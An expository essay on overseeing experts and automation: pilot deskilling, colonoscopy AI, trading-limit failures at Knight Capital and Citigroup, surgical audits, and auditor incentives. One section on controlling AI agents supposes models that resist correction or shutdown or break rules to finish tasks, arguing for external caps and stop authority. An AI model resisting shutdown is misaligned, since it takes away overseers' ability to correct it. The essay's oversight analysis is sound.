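Airlines don't always know how well their pilots fly without automation. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines. About 30% admitted they had limited knowledge of their pilots' manual skills. Most wanted more manual flying on ordinary flights, but many airlines discourage or forbid it. Pilots also avoid it because they fear any deviation will show up in the airline's flight data, and the least experienced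 pilots practise least.

The survey collected managers' opinions and didn't measure skill, so the "crisis" in the title goes further than the evidence. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the results, also described an analysis of one airline outside Europe, where 25% to 30% of pilots used the rudder too much after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. That is a direct sign of poor technique, but without earlier figures we can't tell whether it has become more common. Regulators haven't settled on a strong remedy. The FAA recommends giving pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, is more cautious and advised pilots in a June 2025 bulletin to assess the risks when they do so.

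The best-known evidence on doctors comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

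| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If lost skill caused the fall, three months of using AI was enough to reduce these doctors' detections by about a fifth.

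The last row is a reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. If the AI helped and nothing else had changed, doctors using it should have found adenomas in more than 28.4% of patients, but they found them in fewer. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors also did 1,382 examinations in the later period, against 795 before, so they may have been tired or rushed. The study can't separate these explanations from lost skill because it wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors who had used AI with doctors who hadn't. Its results are a good reason to run such a trial and to keep recording how doctors perform without AI.

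There is even less evidence for other professions. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* raises the question of when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them will lose the ability to notice a missing clause. The worry is reasonable, but the article includes no measurements of lawyers.

### When taking over does harm

Automation can make people safer even when it causes their skills to fade. Leonidov, in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, calls for much more manual practice, but accepts that automation has reduced pilots' workload and made flying safer overall. Suppose an older system fails on 100 of every million flights and pilots recover from 95% of the failures, which leaves five accidents. A newer system fails on only 20 flights per million, but pilots are out of practice and recover from 80% of the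 failures, which leaves four. Passengers are slightly safer, even though each failure is four times as likely to end in an accident. If training had kept the pilots' recovery rate at 95%, there would have been only one accident.

People also take over when they shouldn't. On the Air France flight, the autopilot had already disconnected, but the aircraft would have stayed close to level with only gentle corrections. The pilot pulled hard on the controls, which caused the climb that led to the stall.

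The largest body of evidence on people working with AI comes from ordinary decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better than the AI, and to worsen results where the AI was better. The experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. AI has improved greatly since then, so human corrections probably do harm on more tasks today.

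Averages hide large differences in how well people override a system. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant before trial. When they did so, 90% of the judges made worse decisions than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked and reacted less to dramatic details. A court could therefore gain by allowing overrides only from judges whose past overrides were good, though it would need many cases to identify those judges reliably.

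None of these studies covers the kind of rare emergency for which most people want a human in reserve, such as Qantas flight 32. In 2010 an engine exploded on the flight's Airbus A380, which was carrying 469 people. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* describes how debris cut hundreds of cables, so that the computers worked from meaningless readings. One message suggested pumping fuel from undamaged tanks into damaged ones. The crew knew the computers' information was wrong, ignored such advice and landed safely. Human intervention is most likely to help when, as here, the person has information that the system lacks, and least likely to help when the person sees the same information as a more accurate system and merely disagrees.

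### What makes a takeover possible

Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. The practice has to include surprises, since the Air France co-pilots had rehearsed for failed speed readings, but more or less knew what would happen in the exercise. It also has to teach general methods of diagnosis, because instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Airlines could help by not penalising pilots for small deviations during practice.

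Hospitals could schedule some colonoscopies without AI to maintain doctors' skills and check whether their unaided detection rate is falling. But if the AI does help, the patients examined without it would get slightly worse care. Simulated cases avoid this problem, though they may be a poorer test.

An early warning gives people time to think. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault becomes too large, and the operator then takes over a system already out of control. She wanted such systems to raise an alarm when their corrections became unusual, and to fail obviously. Warnings should also make clear what matters most. After the Air France accident, the BEA recommended studying a specific warning for when the computers detect the kind of fault involved. The NTSB asked for cockpit tools that show pilots which action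 to take first when several alarms sound together.

It is better still if nobody has to take over quickly. Where shutting down is simple and loses little, Bainbridge thought the system should do it automatically. Where a failure can do damage within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the system. An AI agent drafting a contract, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop with little harm if the draft is saved and nobody has signed anything. An agent halfway through moving a company's records needs a more careful design, such as keeping the old copy until someone has checked the new one.

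A safe stopping point is especially valuable to someone who relies on an expert and couldn't do the expert's job even with plenty of warning. A patient can't finish her own operation, but she can ask who would take over from the surgeon, how soon that person could be there, and when they last did the operation. A manager who relies on an AI system can ask the same about the employee who is supposed to step in.

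Airliners have two pilots at the controls, so somebody is already there to step in. Some in the industry want to change this, starting with long cruise flights on which one pilot would fly with the help of automation while the other rested. EASA studied the idea and concluded in June 2025 that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Communications of the ACM reports that EASA's reasons included that current technology cannot cope with a pilot who is incapacitated, exhausted or still groggy from sleep, or properly check whether the pilot is fit to fly. Cockpits would need new technology first. EASA's conclusion puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot, though it does not prove that flying with one pilot must be more dangerous.

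The Air France accident supports EASA's caution, although two pilots were at the controls. The second pilot noticed the climb within about half a minute and told his colleague to descend. A lone pilot would have had to notice it himself. The warning wasn't enough to prevent the accident, partly because the captain had left it unclear who was in charge. The less experienced co-pilot was flying and was nominally the captain's stand-in, but the second pilot increasingly led. When the second pilot briefly took the controls, his colleague took them back without a word. A second person is a much stronger safeguard if both know in advance who decides and when one should take over from the other.

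The captain, who was resting, reached the cockpit about 50 seconds after the first call for him. The aircraft was already stalling and falling fast, and he had not seen what led to the stall. Under the proposal that EASA examined, the second pilot would also be resting for much of the flight and could have to return to an emergency in the same way.

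## Limits and stops: lessons from algorithmic trading

Pilots may have a minute or two to respond to a failure, but a trading algorithm can do a lot of damage in seconds. On 1 August 2012, a faulty system at the American broker Knight Capital made about four million trades in 45 minutes, according to the US markets regulator's order against the firm (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). At that rate, nearly 1,500 trades a second, the system would have made about 7,400 trades in the five seconds that RTS 6 allows for raising an alert.

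Nobody can react that fast, so firms and exchanges decide in advance what an algorithm may not do, and have other software enforce it.

### Who sets each limit, and what gets past it

A hard limit is a bound on size, speed or scope that a system enforces automatically, whatever the expert decides. Whoever sets it needs to know only how large a mistake the firm can afford, not whether a particular trade is wise, so someone without trading expertise can often set it.

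| Control | Who sets it | What triggers it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-size limit | The firm, and often the exchange | One order above a set value or number of shares | A flood of small orders |
| Position limit | The firm, or a broker for its clients | Total holdings above a set value | Bad trades within the limit, and accounts that nobody connected to it |
| Price band | The exchange, and often the firm | A price too far from recent prices | Mistaken orders at normal prices |
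| Message-rate cap | The firm and the exchange | Too many orders or cancellations in a set time | A few enormous orders |
| Kill switch | The firm, its broker or the exchange | Usually a person's decision | Everything the algorithm has already bought or sold |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Exchanges, under rules their regulator approves | A large fall in a share index, such as 7% in a day in the US | One firm's ruin, or a crash in a few shares |

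A firm needs several of these controls because each misses different problems. An order-size limit would stop a single order for a billion shares but allow a million orders for a thousand shares each. Unlike the other controls, the kill switch usually depends on someone noticing the problem and deciding to act, which limits how quickly it can stop trading.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012, Knight updated the router to work with a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that was due to start on 1 August.

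The update was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop once an order was filled. The new code reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on.

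Technicians installed the update in stages from 27 July, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept trading after it had filled each order.

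Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to customers' orders. The account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. The monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

The technicians left the router running while they looked for the fault. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because those servers still had Power Peg and new orders now activated it there too. Only 212 customer orders reached the faulty code. By the time the router stopped, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

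Knight's staff noticed the problem and had the authority to disconnect the router. But they had no procedure for deciding when to do so, and they spent the time trying to find the cause. The SEC concluded that a second technician's check or a procedure for dealing with the emails could have prevented the incident.

### What a faster stop would have saved

Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute and built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, or about $148 million a minute. The table assumes that positions and losses grew steadily, which they surely didn't, but it shows roughly how much different stops would have saved.

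| What stops the router | Time | Positions by then | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| A person who reacts within five minutes | 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| An automatic limit of $5 million in losses | 29 seconds | $72 million | $5 million |
| An automatic limit of $2 million in positions | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.1 million |

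The last row is close to the $2 million limit that Knight had already assigned to the account but hadn't connected to anything that could block orders. A limit that low might also have interrupted legitimate business, but a $200 million limit would still have stopped the router in about 80 seconds.

A position limit is also more dependable than a loss limit in a case like this, because losses may take time to show. When an algorithm's buying pushes up the price, the shares it has just bought can look profitable until the buying stops. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%.

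### Citigroup's blocks and warnings

Citigroup's London trading subsidiary had some of the automatic limits that Knight lacked. On 2 May 2022, a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

In the case described in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader checked an order's value, but the price feed for that field was down, so the system had multiplied the number of units by −1 instead of by the price. The field showed −58,000,000, and the trader carried on.

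| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits before reaching the trading algorithm | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls after trading began | $163 billion |
| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The trader got past every warning but could not override the hard limits, which acted on individual stocks. The system produced a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. With a single click, the trader dismissed all the warnings that could be dismissed. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), one warning concerned the size of the whole order, but it was at the bottom of the list and didn't give the amount because of the missing price data. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

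The algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the day, which gave people time to stop it. The trader saw a strange figure on a risk screen at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10, about 14 minutes after releasing it. By then the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the sale starting, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

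Neither team that was supposed to watch such trades warned the trader in time. One was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't pass on 284 alerts about large orders. While the market fell, it called other desks and read the news to find out why. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

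One more hard limit, on the total value of the order, would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The London desk had only a limit of $2 billion on each stock, so an order covering 349 stocks could in principle have reached $698 billion. But even New York's limit would not have stopped a smaller mistake. If a trader had typed one extra zero, the order would have been for $580 million, and the only safeguard would have been a warning.

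Limits can also weaken over time, and a limit works more like a warning if the people it restrains can raise it themselves. One Citigroup control suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. The bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic was making prices volatile, and didn't review it until after the accident. The PRA also found that derivatives traders had changed a maximum-size limit 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

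The two regulators fined the firm £27.8 million and £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. Citigroup has since added the missing limit and cut the maximum for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

### When the market fails and no firm has broken a limit

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. US regulators traced much of the fall to one investor's algorithm, which was selling about $4.1 billion of share-index futures. It was set to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

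The algorithm followed its user's instructions, and the high-speed traders were largely following their own rules about how much to hold. A firm can't easily detect this kind of problem with its own internal limits, because the damage comes from how different firms' algorithms react to each other. The fall in the futures ended after the exchange's software paused trading in them for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Some individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and the market-wide circuit breakers of the time didn't trip.

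### What the rules require

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls designed to block orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

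The rule was in force when Knight's router failed, so a legal duty to have limits evidently doesn't ensure that somebody connects them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

RTS 6, the EU standard that also applies in the UK, is more specific. It requires price collars, a cap on messages, and limits on the value and volume of each order. Firms must also have a control that disables an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on. That control might well have stopped Power Peg.

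In its 2025 review, the FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten trading firms. At many, an order that breached a limit couldn't leave the firm's servers. But at some, nobody was clearly responsible for the controls, and compliance staff had gaps in their knowledge of both the controls and the algorithms. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations, formal assurances that a firm will fix a problem, with two of the ten.

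This is encouraging, but the review relied on firms' own assessments and records, followed by data requests and meetings. Knight had also assessed itself and concluded that it complied with the US rule.

### Can compliance staff control code they can't read?

Compliance staff who can't read an algorithm's code can't tell whether it trades well. They may still be able to control how much damage it can do, because they can test whether a limit works without understanding the algorithm's decisions. They can ask a technician to send an oversized order through a test copy of the system and see whether anything blocks it. They can also compare each limit with the largest legitimate order of the past year and check who can change the limit.

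Knight's compliance department could have asked such questions in 2011, when it led an assessment that mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Someone with no programming skill could have asked what would stop the router if it kept sending orders indefinitely, and the correct answer would have been "nothing".

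Knight also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on data left over from a test and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Laypeople have difficulty knowing which controls are missing. A list of 50 working limits looks reassuring to someone without the technical knowledge to notice that none of them covers the last step before the exchange. Even specialists could overlook gaps between systems at Citigroup, because it tested each system separately and did not test the path of an order through all of them. Compliance staff can insist on a test of the whole path, but they need technical help to design it. If they only collect signatures from the people who built the system, they have control in name only.

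### Spending caps, permissions and stop authority for AI agents

Someone who delegates work to an AI agent can set similar limits without understanding the work. She can give the agent a prepaid card with $300 on it instead of access to her bank account. She can let it read her files but not delete them, or draft emails but not send them. These limits hold even if she gets tired of reading permission prompts.

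Citigroup's experience suggests that the total matters more than the size of each step. An agent with a cap of $100 per payment can still spend $45,000 by making 500 payments of $90. A company that lets 50 agents each spend $200 a day risks $10,000 a day. The cap therefore belongs on the account that all the agents spend from.

Many of the things an agent can damage are harder to count than money. An agent can stay within its budget and still put a ruinous clause in a contract or send a client's medical records to the wrong person. Narrow permissions can prevent some of these harms, for example by letting the agent send messages only to addresses the user has approved, but they can't prevent a bad clause in a contract the user asked the agent to write.

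Companies are also trying to make AI models accept being stopped. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, would require the company's models never to resist correction or shutdown. The models would also have to treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). An agent would then have less reason to break the code to finish a task, because doing so would count as failing.

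A code of conduct can cover situations that nobody thought to set a limit for, but it works only if training makes the model follow it. A spending cap enforced by the bank works whether or not the model follows the code. Relying on a model's willingness to shut down, without being able to cut off its access, would therefore be unwise.

An organisation also has to decide who may stop an agent and when. At Knight, people with the authority to disconnect the router tried to understand the fault first. It would help to name someone who may stop an agent on suspicion alone. Stopping an agent also has to stop everything it has started, including scheduled tasks and other agents. The organisation should rehearse stopping agents, since Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the order.

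### When stopping does harm

Whether to stop before knowing what is wrong depends on what a needless stop would cost. If p is the chance that something is seriously wrong, stopping is worthwhile when

p × loss prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a needless stop.

Suppose Knight's staff needed five minutes to find the fault, and a broken router would lose $51 million in that time. If disconnecting a healthy router for five minutes would have cost $1 million in lost business, they should have disconnected it once they thought there was a 2% chance of a serious fault. If a needless stop would have cost $50 million, they should have waited until the chance was about 50%.

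Stopping also leaves things as they are, which may be dangerous. A kill switch cancels orders that haven't yet gone through, but the firm still owns whatever its algorithm has bought. When Knight's router stopped, the firm had billions of dollars in unwanted positions. An algorithm that is buying one share and selling another to balance the risk may have completed only one of the two trades when somebody stops it.

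Restarting a trade after a limit has stopped it can cause a loss. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to transfer about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required the firm to buy and sell that number at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it into two and sent the first part, for two million shares. By the time they noticed the rejected sale, the market had closed. The unbalanced purchase had pushed up the price, which dropped back the next morning. The PRA puts the firm's loss at $2.7 million.

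Even a market-wide pause can backfire if traders rush to sell before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading when a major index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker after it closed the market twice in its first four trading days.

It is best to plan for a stop before the work begins, by dividing the work into stages so that it can safely end after any of them. An AI agent that is moving a company's records, for example, could finish one batch before starting the next. Surgeons can do this with some operations but not others, so a patient can ask beforehand when the surgeon could safely stop. She can also limit her consent, for example by agreeing to a biopsy but not to having anything else the surgeon finds removed, unless waiting would put her life in danger.

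## Finding out afterwards: audits, complaints and colleagues who speak up

An automatic limit can stop a trading algorithm that has bought too many shares, but nothing comparable stops a surgeon who cuts a bone in the wrong place. A hospital usually learns about bad surgery afterwards, from a complaint, a worried colleague or a review of old cases. That is too late for some patients, but the hospital can protect later patients if it finds out soon enough.

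### Five years at Great Ormond Street

Yaser Jabbar joined Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, in 2017. He worked in limb reconstruction, in which surgeons straighten or lengthen bones. In June 2022 a colleague raised concerns about his work. The hospital restricted him to simpler operations that August and asked the Royal College of Surgeons to review his practice and the whole orthopaedic service. He went on sabbatical in October and later resigned.

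The College recommended checking about 200 of his patients, but the hospital decided to check everyone he had seen. Eight surgeons from outside the hospital reviewed the records and scans of 789 patients between May 2024 and October 2025. The table shows their conclusions, as reported in Great Ormond Street Hospital's *Patient Recall Findings within the Lower Limb Lengthening and Reconstruction Service* (2026).

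| | Surgical patients | Other patients | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm attributed to Jabbar | 91 (27.3%) | 3 (0.7%) | 94 (11.9%) |
| No harm attributed to him | 235 | 407 | 642 |
| Could not tell | 7 | 46 | 53 |
| Total | 333 | 456 | 789 |

The reviewers graded the harm as severe in 36 of the 94 cases. Some of the harm came from poor decisions or slow treatment of complications rather than the operation itself. The reviewers also attributed harm in three other patients to a different surgeon, who has since left.

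The hospital's outcome figures gave little warning. This kind of surgery has complication rates of 35% to 85%, so a child who did badly didn't stand out. Specialists had no agreed way to measure results, and many of the conditions have no standard treatment, so an unusual method wasn't obviously wrong. Jabbar operated on about 60 patients a year, and as with death rates, it is hard to learn much from such small numbers.

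### Who could have known earlier

Families saw the results first, but in five years the hospital received only seven complaints about Jabbar, five of them about delays, one about his manner and one about the care he gave. Even if that last complaint came from the family of a harmed child, formal complaints covered the care of only one of the 94 harmed patients. Several families had complained to Jabbar himself and felt dismissed. Others didn't know how to raise a concern, or worried that staff would see them as troublemakers and that their child's care would suffer.

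The hospital already had reason to doubt that families trusted it to listen. It had asked a consultancy to review how it responded when things went wrong, and the consultancy reported that some families were so unhappy they felt they had to go to the media (Verita, 2022).

According to the BBC's *Families criticise redacted report into disgraced surgeon*, some staff also told the College's reviewers that some of the operations on children were "inappropriate" or "incorrect", and theatre staff did not always feel confident enough to question surgeons. The reviewers visited in 2023, so it is unclear how many staff recognised the problem while Jabbar was still operating. Their doubts were still better evidence than the private hospitals where he also worked could offer. Two of them told the BBC that they had received no complaints or concerns, but he had operated on only about 20 patients across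 both.

The hospital came closest to discovering the problem in 2021, when it investigated a serious incident involving one of Jabbar's patients. It got an opinion from an outside orthopaedic consultant and told him what he needed to put right for that family. NHS England, which oversees the health service, approved the result. The investigators found no wider concerns, and the hospital didn't review his other cases. The colleague spoke up 13 months later.

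A small sample of those cases might have revealed much more. If 27% of surgical patients came to harm, ten chosen at random would include at least two harmed patients 80% of the time. For a surgeon who harmed 5% of patients, that would happen only 9% of the time. The 5% is an assumption, because the reviewers did not grade a comparable group of other surgeons' patients. Some harm may not have become visible by 2021, and reviewers who know that a surgeon is under suspicion may judge him more harshly. But a case review needs far fewer patients than a death rate does, because it draws on much more information.

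The hospital maintains that the complaints, separately or together, gave it no reason for a wider investigation. An independent investigation began in July 2026, according to NHS England's *Independent Patient Safety Investigation (IPSI) into Limb Lengthening Services* (2026). Under NHS England's *Terms of Reference* (2026), the investigators must consider whether the hospital could have identified the problem sooner, what its board knew, and how often informal concerns became formal complaints.

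Great Ormond Street Hospital's accounts of who raised the alarm in 2022 differ slightly. Its report credits a colleague, while its message to patients, *Orthopaedic review*, mentions concerns from a number of families as well as staff. The hospital restricted his surgery within two months.

Hospitals don't always act on what colleagues tell them. Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon in the West Midlands, was convicted in 2017 of wounding patients with operations they didn't need. Colleagues had raised concerns about his incomplete mastectomies in 2003 and again in 2007, but he kept operating until 2011. The *Report of the Independent Inquiry into the Issues Raised by Paterson* (2020) found that hospitals and regulators had missed repeated opportunities to stop him. Encouraging more staff to speak up would not have been enough, because the people who could act already had the information and did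 too little. At Great Ormond Street, the information seems mostly not to have reached anyone who could act.

### Putting other surgeons in the room

Great Ormond Street Hospital says it has carried out all 122 of the College's recommendations. Many concern training, waiting lists and how to run meetings. The most promising ones bring in people who can judge a surgeon's plan. Surgeons, a radiologist, nurses and other staff now discuss every planned orthopaedic operation beforehand and review the result afterwards.

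For complex limb reconstructions, the hospital's surgeons also meet surgeons from the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital every two weeks to discuss every patient who might need a circular frame. The hospital says some of these cases may be beyond the expertise of its other orthopaedic surgeons. Before this change, even another surgeon in the same department could have found a colleague's work on such cases almost as hard to judge as a layperson would.

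These meetings can still become a formality. Jabbar's colleagues had discussed many of his cases with him, but the outside reviewers found too little discussion of some high-risk ones. They also found that he had changed plans on the day of surgery without recording it. Colleagues can't catch such changes at a meeting before the operation, but they can at the one afterwards if somebody compares the new scans with the agreed plan and asks about every difference.

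The orthopaedic team chooses the cases for a separate monthly meeting on care that has gone wrong, so complications that nobody on the team has recognised will not come up. Surgeons who work together every day may also be reluctant to criticise one another. The outsiders should find criticism easier, but they depend on the operating surgeon to present the case fairly.

The hospital says the service has improved, citing interviews in which staff described better teamwork and families who appreciated the joint meetings. Neither shows whether fewer children are harmed. The service performed 80 limb operations in 2024/25, so outside surgeons could review a random sample of 10 or 20 a year without much difficulty.

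### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways of supervising. In police-patrol oversight, the supervisor inspects a sample of the work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, the supervisor gives those affected a way to complain and investigates when they do. Great Ormond Street's complaints procedure is an example of fire-alarm oversight, while an annual review of randomly chosen operations would be police-patrol oversight.

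McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms usually serve the US Congress better than patrols when it supervises government agencies. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that harmed nobody, and still see only a small share of an agency's work. With fire alarms, citizens and interest groups do most of the watching and bring Congress the cases that voters care about. Congress's apparent neglect of oversight could therefore be a sensible preference for fire alarms.

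This argument assumes that the people affected can recognise a violation. A company that loses its licence knows it and can hire a lawyer, but parents whose child's leg has healed badly can't easily tell whether the surgeon made a mistake, especially if he warned them that complications were common. A patient who has had an unnecessary operation and recovered well may even be grateful for it. Complaints about expert work tend to concern what laypeople can judge, such as rudeness and delay. Six of the seven complaints about Jabbar were of this kind.

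A principal who cannot recognise bad work should therefore rely mainly on patrols, carried out by independent experts. Fire alarms are still useful, because a patrol that checks one case in 20 will probably miss a rare disaster, and because colleagues see things that never get into the records. No routine inspection uncovered the problems at Great Ormond Street. The health regulator later inspected the hospital in response to the case, according to The Independent.

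Relying on people to report problems works better when they have relevant knowledge and little to fear. Suppose a theatre nurse recognises one harmful operation in five and reports 5% of those she recognises. The hospital can expect about 100 harmful operations before her first report. If she reports 25%, it can expect about 20. Training her to recognise every harmful operation would also reduce the number to about 20, but would probably be much harder than making it safe for her to speak.

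Great Ormond Street Hospital has doubled the resources of the service through which staff can raise concerns, and says it is now in the top quarter nationally for the proportion of staff who do. This is probably a good sign, but the figure alone can't show whether staff are braver or have more to report, or what happened after they spoke up. A better measure would include how many concerns led someone independent to examine the work, and what they found.

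An alarm system can also let people raise concerns without knowing what is wrong. The English health service introduced Martha's Rule after the death of a girl called Martha Mills. It lets worried patients, families and staff ask for a second opinion. At Great Ormond Street, senior nurses from outside the team treating the child respond. A parent only needs to say that her child seems to be getting worse. The rule is less useful when a child is recovering normally from an operation the surgeon should never have recommended.

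### When a random audit deters cheating

An audit can also prevent bad work if experts expect it. Suppose a housing association pays a firm to service gas boilers. The firm saves £40 on each boiler by skipping a safety check, and the tenants can't tell. The association sends an independent inspector to a random 5% of the flats and fines the firm £1,000 for every skipped check that the inspector reports. Cheating doesn't pay if

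share audited × chance that the auditor recognises cheating × penalty > gain from cheating.

With a perfect inspector, the expected fine is 0.05 × 1 × £1,000 = £50, so the firm loses an average of £10 each time it skips a check. If the inspector recognises only 60% of skipped checks, the expected fine falls to £30 and the firm gains an average of £10 each time.

| Skipped checks that the inspector recognises | Expected fine when auditing 5% | Share of flats to audit before cheating stops paying |
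|---|---|---|
| 100% | £50 | More than 4% |
| 60% | £30 | More than 6.7% |
| 20% | £10 | More than 20% |
| 3% | £1.50 | Even auditing every flat is not enough |

A lay principal who does the inspections herself is close to the case in the bottom row. She may visit every flat and read every certificate, but she can't recognise a skipped check, so the firm has nothing to fear from her audits. They give her only nominal control, and doing more of them won't help.

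False accusations weaken deterrence further, because they punish honest firms too. If the inspector also wrongly reports 10% of properly serviced boilers, an honest firm pays an average of £5 per boiler in fines. Even if the inspector recognises 60% of skipped checks, a cheating firm then pays on average only £25 more per boiler in fines than an honest one. If the inspector reports good work as often as bad, the fines give the firm no reason to be honest, however large they are.

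The association could raise the fine instead of hiring a better inspector. With a fine of £2,000, the 60% inspector would be good enough. But a firm that can't pay a large fine may go bankrupt, and, as with strict liability, honest firms may refuse the work if an inspector's mistake could ruin them. The audits must also be unpredictable, since a firm that knows which flats the inspector will visit can service those properly and skip the rest.

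None of this deters an engineer who thinks he is doing the job well. Against incompetence, the audit helps only by finding the bad work, and the average number of bad jobs up to and including the first one found is

1 ÷ (share audited × chance that the auditor recognises bad work).

If 5% of flats are audited and the inspector spots 60% of faults, audits catch about one in every 33 faulty boilers on average. If he spots only 20%, they catch one in 100. A surgeon whose mistakes cause lasting injuries needs much more frequent review than this, at least when he is new or has changed his methods.

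### Who pays the auditor

A non-expert who hires an expert auditor is relying on a second person whose work she can't judge. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem when it required many factories to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported honestly risked losing customers.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent technical staff also repeated the emissions measurements at a random sample of the factories.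 In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors reported only about 12% of the factories that broke the limit. In the boiler example, an inspector who reported violations at that rate would have to visit a third of the flats before cheating was no longer worthwhile.

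The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the false reports came mainly from their incentives rather than a lack of skill.

The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd if emissions follow a bell curve. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face serious penalties from the regulator. Accurate reports probably had less effect on factories that expected no punishment.

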